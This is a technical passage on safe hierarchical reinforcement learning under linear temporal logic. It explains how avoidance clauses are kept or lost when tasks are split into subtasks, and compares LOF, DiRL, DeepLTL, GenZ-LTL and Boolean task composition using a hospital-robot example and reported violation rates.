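Rescaling the worker's reward might remove the manager's influence with a smaller drawback. SafeDojo compares a group of trajectories and normalises their rewards and their costs separately before it applies the multiplier. Suppose a worker did this for several attempts at the same subgoal, some straight through the patch and some round it. The normalised gap in reward between the two routes would then equal the normalised gap in cost, whether the subgoal was (5,0) or (8,0), so any multiplier above 1 would favour the route round the patch. But normalising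 would also discard the size of the difference, so the worker would treat a detour of 4 steps and one of 400 alike. This is only a suggestion, because SafeDojo has no manager and gets its groups of trajectories from a learned simulation.

A hard state-wise limit removes the trade-off. If the worker can't choose an action that leads into the water, no intrinsic reward can make it enter. With this limit and the subgoal (8,0), the grid robot reaches (7,1) after 10 steps and the goal after 12, the same as with the careful pair of subgoals. The vehicles in HMARL-CBF work this way, since they may miss a skill's target but may not relax a barrier condition.

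A hard limit reduces the worker's progress when the manager sets poor subgoals. Suppose the patch ran from y = −5 to y = 5. Going round it would first take the worker farther from (6,0), and the worker could not make up that distance within 10 steps, so it would stay on the near side until its time ran out. The manager would have to learn to set a subgoal such as (1,6) first. Like barrier functions, the limit also requires a model of the robot's motion and at least one safe action in every state the manager can lead the robot to.

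## Do avoidance clauses survive when a temporal-logic task is split into subtasks?

A hard limit on the worker helps only if it forbids the right places at the right time. On the grid, the water is always off limits, but many rules apply only until some event occurs. For example, a hospital robot carrying sterile instruments must stay out of the laundry until it has delivered them. When a manager splits such a task into subtasks, each subtask needs the avoidance rules that apply while it runs.

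### Writing the task as a formula

Designers can write such rules in the formal language of linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas consist of propositions, which are true or false at each time step, such as "the robot is in the laundry". Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), it has operators for time:

- $F\,p$, or "eventually $p$", means that $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $G\,p$, or "always $p$", means that $p$ holds now and at every later step.
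- $p\;U\;q$, or "$p$ until $q$", means that $q$ holds at some step and $p$ holds at every step before it.

Let $a$ be the store where the robot collects the instruments, $b$ the operating theatre, $c$ the laundry and $d$ the stairs. The robot must visit $a$ and then $b$, must not enter $c$ before that delivery, and must never enter $d$:

$$\bigl(\neg c \;U\; (a \wedge (\neg c \;U\; b))\bigr) \;\wedge\; G\,\neg d$$

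Formulas that look similar can have weaker avoidance clauses. Let $a$ be the store, $b$ the theatre and $c$ the laundry. In $F(a \wedge F b) \wedge (\neg c\;U\;b)$, the ban on the laundry ends at the first visit to the theatre. If the robot passes through the theatre on its way to the store, it may then carry the instruments through the laundry. The formula $F(a \wedge (\neg c\;U\;b))$ requires only one trip from the store to the theatre that avoids the laundry, so a robot that enters the laundry on the way can go back to the store and start again.

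### From the formula to subtasks

Software can translate an LTL formula into an automaton, which is a set of states joined by arrows. At each time step, the automaton follows the arrow that matches the propositions that are true at the robot's position. The usual type is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. If the four places don't overlap, the automaton for the hospital task is as follows:

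| Automaton state | Stays there while the robot is | Moves on at | Rejects at | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for $a$ | outside $a$, $c$ and $d$ | $a$ | $c$ or $d$ | reach $a$, avoid $c$ and $d$ |
| Waiting for $b$ | outside $b$, $c$ and $d$ | $b$ | $c$ or $d$ | reach $b$, avoid $c$ and $d$ |
| Delivered (accepting) | outside $d$ | – | $d$ | avoid $d$ for ever |

Each avoidance clause becomes a condition for staying in a state, and violating the clause sends the automaton to a rejecting state it cannot leave. The stairs clause applies in all three rows, but the laundry clause no longer applies after delivery. The last subtask has no goal to reach, so training episodes that end on delivery never cover it.

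The manager has to track both the robot's position and the automaton state, because what the robot must avoid depends on both. Outside the laundry door, for example, the right action depends on whether the robot has delivered the instruments.

### How a clause gets lost

Training workers only to reach their targets is the most direct way to lose an avoidance clause. Suppose the way from the store to the theatre takes 20 steps along the corridor and 12 through the laundry. A worker that loses 1 point per step goes through the laundry. The manager has chosen the right subgoals in the right order, and a check at the decision points shows a visit to $a$ followed by a visit to $b$, but the automaton rejected the run when the worker entered the laundry.

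An avoidance clause can also be lost when one subtask ends and the next begins. If a designer attaches the ban on entering the laundry only to the first subtask, the second worker can cross the laundry while carrying the instruments. The opposite mistake is to keep the ban after delivery, which would stop a worker from collecting linen from the laundry if that is the next job.

Overlapping places make the rules harder to state. With four propositions, 16 combinations could hold at one position, and the automaton needs an arrow for each. Suppose the theatre and the laundry share an airlock that counts as part of both. Entering it while the robot is waiting for $b$ completes the delivery, because "until" forbids $c$ only before the step at which $b$ holds, but entering it while the robot is still waiting for $a$ breaks the rule. A worker that avoids every position in $c$ would therefore never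 deliver through the airlock. If the theatre's entrance overlaps with the stairs, entering there always breaks the rule, but a worker whose subtask ends at $b$ could count it as a success.

Finally, the manager may choose a subgoal from which the robot can't meet the next clause. If there are two stores and the only way out of the nearer one leads through the laundry, a manager that picks the nearest subgoal leaves the robot with no legal route to the theatre. This is the handover problem of sequencing skills, but here the automaton determines the conditions for the next skill.

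### Safety costs inside the options

Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, protect avoidance clauses by training them into every option. Their method, LOF, separates a formula into a liveness part, which covers what must happen, and a safety part, which covers what must never happen. It then works as follows:

1. Translate the liveness part into an automaton.
2. Train one option for each subgoal. The option may start anywhere and stops only at its subgoal. Every step has a negative reward, and steps that break the safety part have an extra penalty.
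3. Compute the manager's policy by planning over pairs of automaton state $f$ and position $s$.

Without discounting, and leaving aside events that the robot can't control, the value of an option is

$$Q(f,s,o) = R_o(s) + \max_{o'} Q(f',s_o,o')$$

where $R_o(s)$ is the option's total reward including safety penalties, $s_o$ is its subgoal, and $f'$ is the automaton state after the robot arrives. The manager can therefore take into account both the harm an option would do and the subtasks that follow. In one example, a parent must either pick up a child or buy groceries, and then go home. A greedy manager picks the errand with the lower immediate cost and ends up with a higher total, whereas LOF finds the cheapest complete plan.

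Because every option learns the same safety rule, the manager can run the options in any order without dropping it. But the rule cannot change when the robot reaches a subgoal, so the basic method handles "never $d$" but not "never $c$ before $b$". Araki and colleagues describe a workaround:

- The designer gives each subgoal that appears in the safety part a "safety twin", a separate proposition that is true in the same state.
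- Each option learns a policy for every state of a second automaton that tracks the safety part.
- When the manager starts an option, it passes on the current state of the safety automaton.

The hospital robot would need at least two policies for the theatre option, one that avoids the laundry and one that doesn't. The planning problem also grows, because an option's reward and final safety state then depend on the safety state in which it starts.

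LOF gives finishing the task priority over avoiding penalties. The proof that the robot always finishes assumes that rewards are negative but finite and that episodes end only at the goal. Never finishing then has a value of minus infinity, which is worse than any penalty. If the stairs are the only way to the theatre, the best policy takes the stairs, however large the penalty. With discounting, the priority can reverse. At −1 per step and γ = 0.99, wandering forever has a value of only −100, so a penalty of 1,000 would keep the robot off the stairs, and it would never deliver the instruments. The experiments used no discounting.

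Araki and colleagues suggest that designers who want to put safety first end the episode at a violation. With the same undiscounted negative rewards, this fails when there is no safe route, because stepping onto the stairs ends the episode after a finite amount of negative reward, while staying safe accumulates negative reward forever. The designer would also have to give waiting zero reward, or use discounting and a large enough penalty for violations.

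The experiments covered package delivery on a grid, a two-jointed arm that reaches for coloured balls, and a simulated robot arm that packs food, with four tasks in each, such as "deliver package $a$ or $b$, then $c$". LOF needed only 10 to 50 planning updates to fit its trained options to a new task, compared with about 50 to 250 for a version that wasn't given the automaton's transitions. Reward machines, which learn a policy for each automaton state, learned much more slowly than LOF but eventually earned more reward in the two arm settings. Araki and colleagues explain that these policies can use the arm's momentum between subgoals.

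These results are weak evidence about avoidance. Only the grid task had obstacles, and its safety rule was always "never enter an obstacle", so it didn't test bans that end partway through a task. The experiments also used total reward as a proxy for satisfying the formula.

### One policy for each edge of a task graph

A ban that changes during the task is easier to handle when each stage has its own policy. DiRL, which Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, introduced, uses a specification language with four constructions: "achieve" a condition, do one thing and then another, do one thing or another, and do something while "ensuring" a condition. In this language the hospital task is

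$$\bigl((\text{achieve } a;\ \text{achieve } b)\ \text{ensuring } \neg c\bigr)\ \text{ensuring } \neg d$$

DiRL turns a specification into a graph whose vertices are regions to reach and whose edges are subtasks. Each edge has a set of safe trajectories, and an "ensuring" clause removes the trajectories that break its condition from every edge within its brackets. When the inner brackets ban the laundry and the outer brackets ban the stairs, adding "; achieve $c$" between the two closing brackets creates an edge with only the ban on the stairs. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when it satisfies the graph.

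The meaning differs slightly from LTL in two ways. "Ensuring" also covers the last state of an edge, so a delivery through the shared airlock would fail. The specification counts as satisfied once the robot has completed it, so the ban on the stairs ends on delivery, whereas in the LTL formula it lasts forever.

The manager in DiRL is a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a graph by always extending the cheapest path found so far. The cost of an edge is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the edge's policy succeeds. Adding these costs is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the cheapest path is the one most likely to succeed. Suppose the two stores have these success probabilities:

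| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start to near store | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Start to far store | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Near store to theatre, avoiding the laundry | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Far store to theatre, avoiding the laundry | 0.95 | 0.05 |

DiRL first trains policies for the two edges from the start. The near store has the lowest cost, so DiRL next trains a policy from there to the theatre and finds a total cost of 1.21. The far store now has the lowest cost of the remaining vertices, so DiRL trains a policy from there to the theatre and finds a total cost of 0.16. It therefore chooses the route through the far store, which succeeds 86% of the time, compared with 30% for the near one. If the route from the near store to the theatre had been 95% reliable, the search would have stopped at a cost of 0.06 without training a policy from the far store.

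Training in this order also lets each policy start in the states where the robot ends up after following the best path found so far. Like Nouri and colleagues' method, this needs a simulator that can restart from saved states.

The planner treats a policy that runs out of time on 5% of trips the same as one that falls down the stairs on 5% of trips, because both have a success probability of $P$ = 0.95. A designer who considers a fall worse would have to estimate the two failure probabilities separately and cap the one for falls.

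Jothimurugan and colleagues report that DiRL outperformed earlier methods at navigating a set of rooms and at moving a block with a simulated robot arm. The amount of training it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the specification.

### Formulas the robot hasn't seen

DiRL trains its policies for one specification, and LOF can rearrange its options but not easily change their safety rules. Some later methods train a single worker that can follow any formula over a known set of propositions. They train it on many sampled reach-avoid subtasks. At test time, they translate the new formula into an automaton and derive the subtasks from it.

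DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) gives the worker the whole sequence of subtasks, each with a set to reach and a set to avoid. On its way to the store, the hospital robot would already have its next subtask, which is to reach the theatre while still avoiding the laundry. It could then choose the store from which it can do that.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) proposes GenZ-LTL, which gives the worker only the current subtask. Guo and colleagues argue that policies trained on sequences of subtasks have trouble with sequences longer than those seen in training, and that the number of possible sequences grows too fast for training to cover them all. A robot may also be unable to perceive later subgoals yet. When they limited the robot's view to half of the environment, GenZ-LTL succeeded more often and had fewer violations than DeepLTL.

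In training, GenZ-LTL works as follows:

1. Pick a random subgoal $\sigma$, which consists of one combination of propositions to reach and a set of combinations to avoid.
2. Give a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the target. Record a safety signal $h$ of 1 in any state to avoid and −1 elsewhere.
3. If the robot enters a state to avoid, end the episode. If it reaches the target, pick a new subgoal that its current position neither completes nor violates.
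4. Learn the expected reward $V_r$, the reachability value $V_h$, which is the highest $h$ still to come, and a Lagrange multiplier for each combination of state and subgoal.

Training seeks a policy that maximises $V_r$ while keeping $V_h \le 0$, with the learned multiplier $\lambda(s,\sigma)$ weighting violations. Unlike the single multiplier of an ordinary constrained worker, $\lambda(s,\sigma)$ depends on the subgoal, so it can be larger for subgoals where violations earn more reward.

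When outcomes are random, the constraint allows some violations, because the learner fits $V_h$ to an average over sampled trajectories. If the robot enters a forbidden region with probability $p$, the average of 1 (entering) and −1 (not entering) is $2p-1$, which is below zero for any $p$ under one half. The loss of future reward when an episode ends probably also helps keep violations low.

GenZ-LTL also reduces what the worker has to observe. In the navigation tests, the robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour of region. GenZ-LTL gives the worker two sets instead, one for the target and one for the nearest region it must avoid, whatever their colours. A worker trained this way can avoid a colour it has never seen if the same kind of sensor detects it. A new kind of proposition, such as a speed limit, would need new training.

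### Choosing and switching subgoals

At test time, GenZ-LTL searches the automaton for paths that lead to a repeating cycle through an accepting state. It collects the subgoals that advance along such a path and selects the one with the highest value of

$$V_r(s,\sigma) - \lambda(s,\sigma)\,V_h(s,\sigma)$$

The worker pursues that subgoal until the automaton state changes. The choice of subgoal is greedy. The nearer of the two stores probably scores higher, since the robot reaches it sooner and with less risk. Once the robot is there, the automaton changes state and the theatre is the only subgoal left.

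Some subgoals are impossible from the start. Guo and colleagues tested the formula "avoid yellow until you reach either magenta or a place that is both blue and green" on maps where blue and green never overlapped. The blue-and-green subgoal looked closer than magenta, so its learned value was usually higher. The earlier methods could not abandon it and got stuck. GenZ-LTL sets a time limit slightly longer than the longest time any subgoal took after training, after which it marks the subgoal as unsatisfiable and switches to the best remaining one.

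Guo and colleagues argue that switching subgoals is sound because the robot has respected the avoid set throughout the failed attempt. All the subgoals available in one automaton state have the same avoid set, so respecting it for one subgoal respects it for the others. If the robot has stayed out of yellow while looking for the overlap, the automaton is still in the same state and magenta still completes the task.

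The argument depends on the worker having obeyed the avoid set, which a learned worker doesn't always do. The argument also covers only the rules broken so far, and the robot may have moved somewhere from which it can't safely reach the alternative. If the theatre subgoal times out while the robot is in the near store, there is no other subgoal to switch to, and GenZ-LTL reports failure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may still be satisfiable, and suggest trying other sequences if the robot can restart in the same environment. Stopping is still better than carrying the instruments through the laundry, as the reach-only worker does.

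### Violation rates on unseen formulas

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with DeepLTL and three other methods on 16 formulas that none of them had trained on. Half the formulas were for a 7 × 7 grid of letters and half for a simulated robot that moves among coloured zones. Each method trained for 15 million steps, and each result is an average over five random seeds with 100 trials per seed.

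A single wrong step can permanently violate only nine of these formulas. The other seven put their avoidance clauses inside an "eventually" or have none, so the robot can try again after a mistake. GenZ-LTL, DeepLTL and RAD-embeddings, a method that learns a representation of the whole automaton, had no violations on these seven. Including them in the average makes violations look rarer than they are on the other nine, so the table covers only those nine. It shows the share of trials that satisfied each formula, followed by the share that violated it. LTL2Action encodes the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied.

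| Method | Letter grid, four formulas | Coloured zones, four shorter formulas | Coloured zones, one longer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 96% / 0% | 99% / 1% | 97% / 1% |
| DeepLTL | 80% / 2% | 91% / 4% | 78% / 12% |
| RAD-embeddings | 81% / 11% | 94% / 4% | 62% / 2% |
| LTL2Action | 48% / 27% | 57% / 17% | 8% / 49% |

The longer formula requires the robot to avoid magenta and yellow until it reaches blue, then to avoid green until it reaches yellow, and then to visit two more colours while obeying another avoidance clause. RAD-embeddings violated the formula in 2% of trials but failed to finish the task in more than a third. The fifth method, GCRL-LTL, had average violation rates of 8% on the letter grid and 5% on the shorter zone formulas.

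Rules that must hold forever are a harder test. Guo and colleagues ran six tasks, including "keep visiting blue and green, and never enter yellow or magenta", for ten times the training length.

| Method | Violations, three letter-grid tasks | Violations, three coloured-zone tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 0%, 0%, 0% | 7%, 3%, 3% |
| DeepLTL | 4%, 9%, 9% | 39%, 38%, 13% |
| GCRL-LTL | 18%, 30%, 30% | 37%, 40%, 14% |

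In the blue-and-green task, GenZ-LTL completed an average of 55 rounds, or about 110 subgoals, in the trials without a violation. If the risk is the same for each subgoal, its 7% violation rate implies a risk of about 0.07% per subgoal. DeepLTL completed 30 rounds and had a violation rate of 39%, which implies about 0.8% per subgoal. Even at the lower risk, about half of all runs would have a violation within 1,000 subgoals.

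GenZ-LTL's advantage was larger with a four-legged robot, which is harder to control. On the same four shorter zone formulas, GenZ-LTL satisfied the formula in 95% of trials and violated it in 4%, while DeepLTL satisfied it in 9% and violated it in 23%. On the longer formula, the violation rate rose to 8% for GenZ-LTL and 39% for DeepLTL. In a test with up to ten colours, six of them new to the worker, GenZ-LTL's violation rate stayed at 2% to 3%.

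All these figures come from GenZ-LTL's developers, who also wrote the harder half of the 16 formulas. They tested every method with its most typical action in each state rather than sampling from its policy. DeepLTL's developers had used sampling on the letter grid, and in a side test sampling raised both DeepLTL's success rate and its violation rate. The ablation supports the claim that the constraint itself matters. When a forbidden zone lay between the robot and its target, GenZ-LTL was safer than DeepLTL even without the simplified sensor readings, and adding them made it safer still.

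### Why "not" needs its own training

GenZ-LTL trains one worker on many combinations of things to reach and avoid. A designer might instead train a worker for each region and combine them when a formula requires it. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) shows how this affects avoidance clauses. It builds on Boolean task algebra, an earlier method in which the learner estimates a value $Q(s,g,a)$ for heading towards each region $g$ under each task. The robot can then combine tasks without further training, using the smaller of the two values for "task 1 and task 2" and the larger for "task 1 or task 2". For "not", it subtracts the task's value from the sum of the values for the best and the worst possible task.

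The earlier algebra determines only where the robot ends up, so a robot told to reach $C$ and not $A$ may pass through $A$ on its way to $C$. Leahy and colleagues define two kinds of safer path. A minimum-violation path passes through as few other regions as possible. A prioritised-safety path avoids certain regions completely and passes through as few of the rest as possible.

They produce these paths with a ladder of penalties, each $C_p$ times the one below. $C_p$ is roughly the number of steps the robot may detour to avoid a region. With a step reward of −0.1 and $C_p = 50$, a step in an ordinary unwanted region has a reward of −5, and a step in a region that the task rules out has a reward of −250. Suppose the robot can reach $C$ in 10 steps, one of them in $A$, or in 20 steps, two of them in other unwanted regions:

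| Route | Reward if $A$ is an ordinary unwanted region | Reward if the task rules out $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, one in $A$ | −5.9 | −250.9 |
| 20 steps, two in other regions | −11.8 | −11.8 |

Algebraic negation can produce only the first column. The values for "reach $A$" include only the ordinary penalty for passing through $A$, the same as for any other region. Negation reverses which regions are good places to stop, but it can't add a heavy penalty that was absent from training. To get the second column, the designer has to train "not $A$" as a separate task with that penalty. The difference matters for a temporal-logic task because passing through a region can change the automaton's state. If entering $A$ leads to the rejecting state, a minimum-violation path through $A$ makes the run fail.

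### How prioritised safety can cause endless loops

Combining two separately trained avoidance tasks can leave a robot stuck. Suppose the robot stands in a corridor 10 cells long and can reach its goal through region $A$ at the left end, region $B$ at the right end, or a third route through regions $D$ and $E$. If the task is to reach the goal while avoiding $A$ and $B$, the robot should take the third route.

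The worker for "not $A$" learns to leave through $B$, because $B$ is only one unwanted region and the third route has two. The worker for "not $B$" learns to leave through $A$ for the same reason. For each action, the combined policy takes the lower of the two workers' values, which is the value for the farther gateway. That value is highest in the middle of the corridor, so the robot walks there. Any step from the middle makes at least one gateway farther away, so the next step takes the robot back. If it can't stand still, it steps back and forth for ever. Neither worker's values favour the third route, although it is the correct solution to the combined task.

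Leahy and colleagues call these loops chattering. The robot breaks no rule while it loops, but it never completes the task. They offer two ways to guarantee that loops don't occur:

- The designer trains "not $A$ and not $B$" as a single task in advance, and uses only one such task at a time.
- The learner also stores values for paths that may pass through particular other regions at a lower penalty, such as the path through $D$ and $E$. Covering every possible set of regions would multiply the stored values by 2 to the power of the number of regions.

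They report that prioritised safety often worked without either measure. Their proofs assume that actions have predictable results and that the learned values are exact. They showed example paths in two grid worlds and a physics simulation, choosing the best policies from four random seeds, and did not measure violation rates. They found that the penalties made training harder. In the grid world with image observations, they added the penalties only after the robot had learned to reach its targets.

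GenZ-LTL avoids chattering between "not" tasks much as the first measure does. Its worker trains on whole avoid sets, so avoiding both $A$ and $B$ is a single subtask with its own values.
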